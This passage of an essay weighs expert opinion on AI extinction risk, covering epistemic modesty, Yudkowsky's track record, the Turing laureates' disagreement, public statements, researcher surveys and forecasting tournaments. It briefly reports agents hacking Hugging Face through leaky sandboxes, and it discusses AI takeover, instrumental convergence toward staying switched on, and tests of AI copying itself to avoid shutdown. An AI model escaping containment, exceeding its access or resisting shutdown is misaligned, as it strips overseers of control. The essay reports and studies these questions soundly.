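| 99.99% | 33.5% | 66.9% |

Under the second method, an expert who goes from 99% to 99.99% doubles the reader's final estimate, so the method is risky with anyone who tends to be overconfident.

Both methods also keep the answer between the two estimates being combined, which is sometimes wrong. If two people begin at 50% and independent pieces of evidence move each of them to 70%, someone with both pieces should be about 84% confident in the claim, but both methods would give 70%. Neither method supplies the weight of 0.3, which has to come from evidence about the expert, such as the kinds Goldman listed.

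### Should people always go with the experts?

Epistemic modesty is the view that a person's beliefs should mostly follow the balance of expert and peer opinion. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) defends a strong version, in which people should give their own convictions no more weight than those of one other equally reliable person.

Lewis's main argument is about symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed all the evidence about a particular tree. Adam is 80% sure it is an oak and Beatrice 40%. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either and should say 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because being Adam is not evidence that Adam is right. If Adam moved back towards 80% because the leaves still looked like oak leaves to him, he would be counting the leaves twice, since they had already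 shaped his first estimate.

Lewis notes that the error of an average falls with the square root of the number of guesses, so the average of 100 people's guesses should have a tenth of the error of one person's. This assumes that their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 guesses reduces the error by only about 30%.

Lewis thinks laypeople should move nearly all the way to the experts' view when the experts know more, just as someone with a sundial should go by an atomic clock if they can read one. When the experts are divided, laypeople should have little confidence in any answer. To anyone who thinks the experts are biased, he asks, "How are you better?" Showing that economists have political biases doesn't give an amateur with the same biases a reason to trust their own view over the economists'.

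Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, rejected modesty as a general rule. He argued that people should use everything they know about their own reliability, including specific facts about how they reason. As he understood the modest rule, they could use only a broad description of themselves, such as "someone who thinks their reasoning is good", which also fits cranks. He compared this to someone judging whether they are awake only from the fact that they think they are. Dreamers often think so too, so that person might put the chance of being awake at about two in three, even though anyone reading this has much better evidence that they are awake.

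He also asked why modest people don't believe in God, as most of the world does. Lewis gives theism a probability of about 10%. He discounts its popularity because believers don't reach their belief independently, and discounts the many theists among philosophers of religion because believers may be more likely to enter that field. But these adjustments require judgments about religion and about who understands it. *How modest should you be* makes the general point that the arguments on a question should sometimes affect one's beliefs, even if only by affecting whom one counts as a peer or a superior. Lewis concedes that weighing different groups of experts starts to resemble judging the question directly.

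The dreaming example defeats a rule that ignores specific evidence about reliability, but Lewis's version allows such evidence. His main disagreement with Yudkowsky is about how often people can tell that they know better than the experts. Lewis thinks even the best contrarians he knows of are wrong more often than not, though they do better than chance. Yudkowsky thinks people can learn to recognise when institutions are failing, though he warns in *Living in an Inadequate World* that a sloppy thinker will find a reason to dismiss the physicists every time. Neither offers a systematic count of how such judgments turn out. Yudkowsky does defer in some cases. He says he became reluctant to disagree with a colleague, Anna Salamon, after he overruled her on a project and two months of work failed.

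### Keeping independent impressions separate

Deference causes trouble when people report their conclusions without saying how they reached them. Suppose Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely and Beatrice thinks 40%. She defers to him halfway and announces 60%. Charlie, who thinks 40%, averages their figures with his own and gets (80 + 60 + 40)/3 = 60%. Had Beatrice announced her own view, he would have got (80 + 40 + 40)/3 = 53%. As Lewis points out in this example, the higher figure counts Adam's opinion one and a half times.

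When many people defer to the same expert, one opinion can look like a consensus. If a well-known researcher gives an estimate of 50% and ten readers adopt it, a survey of all eleven will show unanimous agreement that rests on one person's reasoning.

The usual remedy is to report an independent impression, which is what one would believe from the arguments and evidence without counting others' opinions. Someone might say, "My own impression is 5%, but after considering other people's views I would act on 15%." Other people can then use the 5% in their own estimates without counting anyone's opinion twice. *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief* (Everett, 2015) draws a similar distinction between believing what is most probable on all the evidence, including testimony, and believing what the objective evidence and arguments alone support.

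Keeping the two apart also lets people defer and still think for themselves. If everyone simply adopted the consensus, nobody would discover if it was wrong. Lewis quotes economist Scott Sumner, who develops and argues for his own economic theories but says that if he were made dictator, he should follow the consensus on policy.

### The argument over deferring to Yudkowsky

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, responded that people should not defer to him more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time thinking about AI risk. Garfinkel took the danger seriously, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits. But he worried that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's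 much higher estimate because of who he was, or because people they trusted had deferred to him. (Yudkowsky had not asked anyone to defer, as Garfinkel acknowledged.)

His evidence was Yudkowsky's track record, which included two wrong predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky predicted that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy humanity would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

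A third example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected a sudden takeoff, in which a few programmers with little computing power would find some key insights and build an AI that improved itself and soon took over the world. Garfinkel pointed out that AI progress had instead depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fitted Hanson's view better. This is strong evidence against the idea that a small team with little computing power could build such an AI, but weaker evidence against sudden takeoff itself, because a large AI project might still improve itself very quickly.

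Garfinkel also argued that Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as much stronger than they were, and had not publicly acknowledged this pattern of mistakes. He called his own examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. A list of someone's worst predictions can show a kind of mistake they are prone to, but not how often they are right.

After a long discussion, Garfinkel also conceded that he had not properly supported his main claim, because he had not weighed the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights. He said he should have explained how he chose his examples, which was to use the ones that came to mind after he had read through old documents and formed a poor impression. He would also have qualified or dropped the one about Yudkowsky's use of a theorem on rational choice. He still believed that Yudkowsky's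 record showed a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions.

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that originality matters more than calibration, meaning how well someone's stated probabilities match how often they are right. He argued that few people had produced important new ideas about AI risk, that most people with cleaner track records had never made a bold prediction, and that anyone breaking new ground would have a mixed record. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but preferred to correct for this and then give him substantial weight. As an illustration, he suggested halving Yudkowsky's confidence and giving the result about 30% of the total weight.

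The choice of method affects the answer, though perhaps less than the heated argument suggests. Suppose Yudkowsky says 99% and 19 other researchers each say 5%. Giving all 20 equal weight gives an estimate of 9.7%. Ngo's method, with the other 70% of the weight on the 5% view, gives about 18%.

Ngo later argued that when people have very different worldviews, one should compromise between the policies they recommend rather than average their probabilities. One of his examples is a student deciding whether to apply to MIT. One adviser thinks she would probably get in but regret going. Another thinks she would love it but has almost no chance of getting in. Both would tell her not to put much effort into applying. But if she separately averages their estimates of her chances and of how much she would like it, she sees a fair chance of a fairly good outcome, and applies. When dividing a budget,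 one might assign each worldview a share and spend it on what is most important according to that worldview.

Someone still has to decide how large the shares should be. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that cutting a worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the resources. A reader also can't infer the probability of extinction from a compromise between policies.

Garfinkel replied to Ngo that unusually original thinkers do not always give unusually reliable probabilities. Most people in the discussion already agreed that AI risk was worth taking seriously, and they needed to know whether the danger was closer to 5% or 99%. He would still defer somewhat more to pioneers, other things being equal, because they have had longer to think. But pioneers can become attached to their theories, and some were early only because they were more confident than the evidence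 justified. He noted that the first person to take the laboratory-leak theory of Covid seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true.

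## Whose opinion on AI risk deserves weight?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind today's AI. They now disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity, so people on either side can cite an eminent researcher.

Hinton estimates a 10% to 20% risk that AI will cause human extinction within the next few decades (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). When Channel 4 News asked him in November 2026 whether AI might exterminate mankind, he replied, "I think there is a significant chance of that" (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). Bengio gave his own warning the same month in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

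Yann LeCun told Forlini (2026) that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* quotes him in its title, but he used the words "zero concerns" about a narrower subject, the year's rogue AI incidents, such as the one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction. He argued that AI improves gradually and in many areas at once, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear (Park Ji-eun, iNews24, 2026).

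Hinton and LeCun draw opposite conclusions from the same incidents in July. Hinton says people used to dismiss rogue agents that talk to each other as science fiction, and now "it's all happened". LeCun calls the incidents "totally preventable". He says the agents did what people had asked them to do, and that the companies had built leaky sandboxes (the closed environments in which they test agents). Both could be right about July, but they disagree about whether companies will do better at containing much more capable systems. Even if these incidents were preventable, companies may fail to prevent the next one.

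The Turing Award is good evidence that all three men understand neural networks. It can't help anyone choose between them, because they all have it.

### Does building AI make someone good at forecasting it?

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an online essay from 2023, considers how much weight the pioneers' achievements should lend to their views on AI risk. In their favour, they kept working on neural networks when most of the field preferred symbolic AI, which builds intelligence out of explicit rules. They were right about something important that most of their colleagues got wrong.

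They may have been partly lucky. The essay argues that they chose neural networks because the networks resemble the brain, but that the networks probably succeed because they represent data richly. A commenter replied that the brain's abilities were a perfectly good reason to imitate it. The essay also points out that the three, like nearly everyone else, failed to foresee how fast AI would progress in the years before 2023. It concludes that their views deserve more weight than most other sources, but that any one person's view should count for less on this question than on most others, because nobody is a real expert on it.

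An engineer who tries a new kind of network usually finds out fairly soon whether it works, and can learn from hundreds of failures. Nobody has had that sort of practice at predicting what happens when machines become more capable than people.

Their other predictions have a mixed record. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In 2022 LeCun said that no language model trained on text alone, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. Bengio says that until ChatGPT appeared, he had underestimated how advanced the field was.

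Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further in September 2026, saying that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the 10% to 20% figure was "not grounded on science". Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. Huang is right that no experiment or body of past cases produces a figure like 15%. But *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as saying "there is a 0% chance" of AI doomsday, a much stronger claim with no better scientific basis.

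Hinton has since made a prediction that people can check sooner. Booth (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton* that he warned AI could trigger a large-scale incident in 2026 or 2027, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. Since he said only that it could happen, he would not be proved wrong if neither year brought such an incident. A blackout caused by AI would show that it can do serious damage, though far short of extinction.

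### Who has something to gain?

Almost everyone in this argument has a stake in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies want more of. LeCun has founded an AI company, AMI Labs. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safe AI, and the governments of Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That money would be harder to justify if the risk were negligible.

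People's interests can also affect their views without their noticing. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), Bengio admits that for years he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" and played down colleagues' warnings so he could keep doing work he loved. This is unusually direct evidence of how AI researchers' interests can lead them to a reassuring view of the risks. But it is his own explanation of a view he has since dropped, and it doesn't show that his new view is correct.

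The motives of AI company heads are the hardest to judge. Huang says those who warn of doomsday "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". LeCun is equally impatient with the warnings but thinks they hurt the industry, and calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, a chief executive who warns about his own product is speaking against his commercial interest, which makes him more believable. But the commercial harm may be small. Kennedy notes that investors eagerly bought Anthropic's shares despite its chief executive's warnings.

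### What does signing a statement commit someone to?

A statement with many signatures avoids relying on one person's opinion. Its value as evidence depends on what the signatories endorsed, and most statements are short enough to leave much of that unclear.

| Statement | Signatories | What they endorsed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Prominent AI scientists and other public figures | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | How large the risk is and what to do about it |
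| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Over 50,000 people | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | How likely a disaster is without a ban |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Over 1,100 employees of AI companies | The US government should support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research | Whether anyone should slow down now |

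The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, reported in AI Safety Newsletter, calls for much more than the 2023 one, so we learn more about what people want from their signing it. But most of its 50,000 signatories can't be AI specialists, so their number is better evidence of public feeling than of expert opinion.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) agreed that there is "a real risk" of AI progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* likewise reports that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause. The signers gave varied reasons in comments on the statement's website. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Christian Ryan of Anthropic wanted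 American support for the sake of "the liberties of the free world". Laura Weidinger of Google said that if AI is as transformational as electricity, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it.

Critics of such statements complain, among other things, that organisers publish only the names of people who signed, so a count of signatures can't show what share of a field agrees. According to Willison, the July list grew from 1,171 names to 1,324 within days, but nobody can turn either number into a percentage without knowing how many employees saw the list and decided not to sign.

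A list can still disprove the claim that only cranks or outsiders are worried. The July signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief executive of Anthropic. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz took the letter as evidence of how much support such an idea could get. He also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. This made signing less risky for their staff, so their signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than if they had defied their employers.

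Other critics question the motives of people who warn about AI risk. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that many of the young people at AI companies who talk this way are naive and aren't really engineers, and that resigning lets them feel virtuous and important. He meant employees like Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was widely publicized. The description doesn't fit the senior scientists at the top of the July list, who have built the systems in question and haven't resigned.

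In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raises a different objection, that AI is already causing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made things worse. He may be right about where attention should go, but this has no bearing on how likely extinction is. Some of the July signatories were also worried about the present, including Dawn Song of Meta, who pointed to AI agents that can already find and exploit flaws in real software.

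Marcus handles Coxon's testimony more carefully than many who cited it. He says that Coxon, after about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, was well placed to report what people there were thinking, but that some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. Similarly, employees' signatures are good evidence about the mood inside the companies and what their newest systems can do, but much weaker evidence about whether humanity will survive.

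### What do surveys of AI researchers show?

Surveys can include people who would never sign a public statement. The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known one in 2023 and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It contacted researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them took part, a response rate of about 15%. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

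The answers depend heavily on wording. A separate group of respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. This is higher than the first group's median, so the two answers can't both be right, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The survey also asked in two ways when machines would surpass people. Researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance that it could fully automate every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

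The format of an answer can matter even more. In a 2023 experiment on members of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. AI researchers' answers may depend less on the format. Still, their median of 5% shows only that many of them think the risk is not negligible, and doesn't measure the risk itself.

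It is also unclear how much thought the respondents had given the subject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics, after emailing 1,090. Of the 111 respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. And 42% thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best humans, is too far away to be worth worrying about.

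Field also tested how well people knew basic ideas of AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or very well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

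People who knew these ideas tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. If so, the opinion of a typical machine learning researcher should count for less on this question.

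The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. About one in ten of Field's respondents worked on AI safety, and they would have strengthened the pattern by being both better informed and more worried than the others. The link was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it explained only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field also had people read short passages, some of which argued that advanced AI is dangerous, and found no clear change in their views. The most worried people knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so sceptics could make a similar complaint about them.

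### Are forecasters better judges than AI experts?

One response to these problems is to ask superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 superforecasters and domain experts together for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

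By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on four questions about AI progress, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what actually happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%.

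The experts did better on AI, but they expected too much progress in other technologies. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Experts may simply be optimistic about technology, which would make their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change.

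The correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of existential risk was close to zero, so the institute could not use accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust, as it had hoped to do.

### What can the 2026 results show?

The institute now runs a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys leading computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median forecast among its 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians had then solved only one of these seven problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. In September 2026 OpenAI solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has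 Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported.

The event happened 14 years before 2040, which is consistent with a forecast of 60% by that year. The panel's forecasts for earlier dates are a harder test. According to Bazir, the experts also gave probabilities for 2027 and 2030, and the 2030 figure was 20%. Events with a 20% chance should still happen one time in five, so this one result can't show that the panel is badly calibrated.

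The event is some evidence about which panellists to trust on AI progress. A quarter of them had given it a probability above 81% for 2040, and another quarter had given it less than 30%. Suppose a reader began with equal trust in a panellist who said 81% and one who said 30%. The first panellist had rated the event 2.7 times as likely as the second had (81/30), so the reader should now be about 73% confident that the first panellist had the better picture.

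Other forecasts have erred in the same direction. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR defines a task's length as the time it would take a human expert. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. An Anthropic model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. These misses are not independent, however, as they could all come from a single mistake about how quickly AI was improving.

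The same survey asked about AGI, this time meaning AI that can outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if they did, expected that agreement by 2050. Together, those answers suggest only about a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters gave a date of 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. In the 2022 tournament, they had expected slower AI progress than the experts did, so some of them seem to have learned from their mistakes. Both groups answered months before the Navier–Stokes proof.

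People can agree about AI's progress and still disagree about its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them read and argue for eight weeks. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. Yet the worried group finished with a median estimate of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.12%.

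The institute chose the participants because they disagreed. People connected to effective altruism, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously, had recommended the worried ones. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence about experts in general. How little it shrank is more informative. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the worried group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones.

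The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was a test by METR or a similar group showing that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the result to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics gave low estimates but weren't complacent. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and someone with that view could have signed the 2023 statement.
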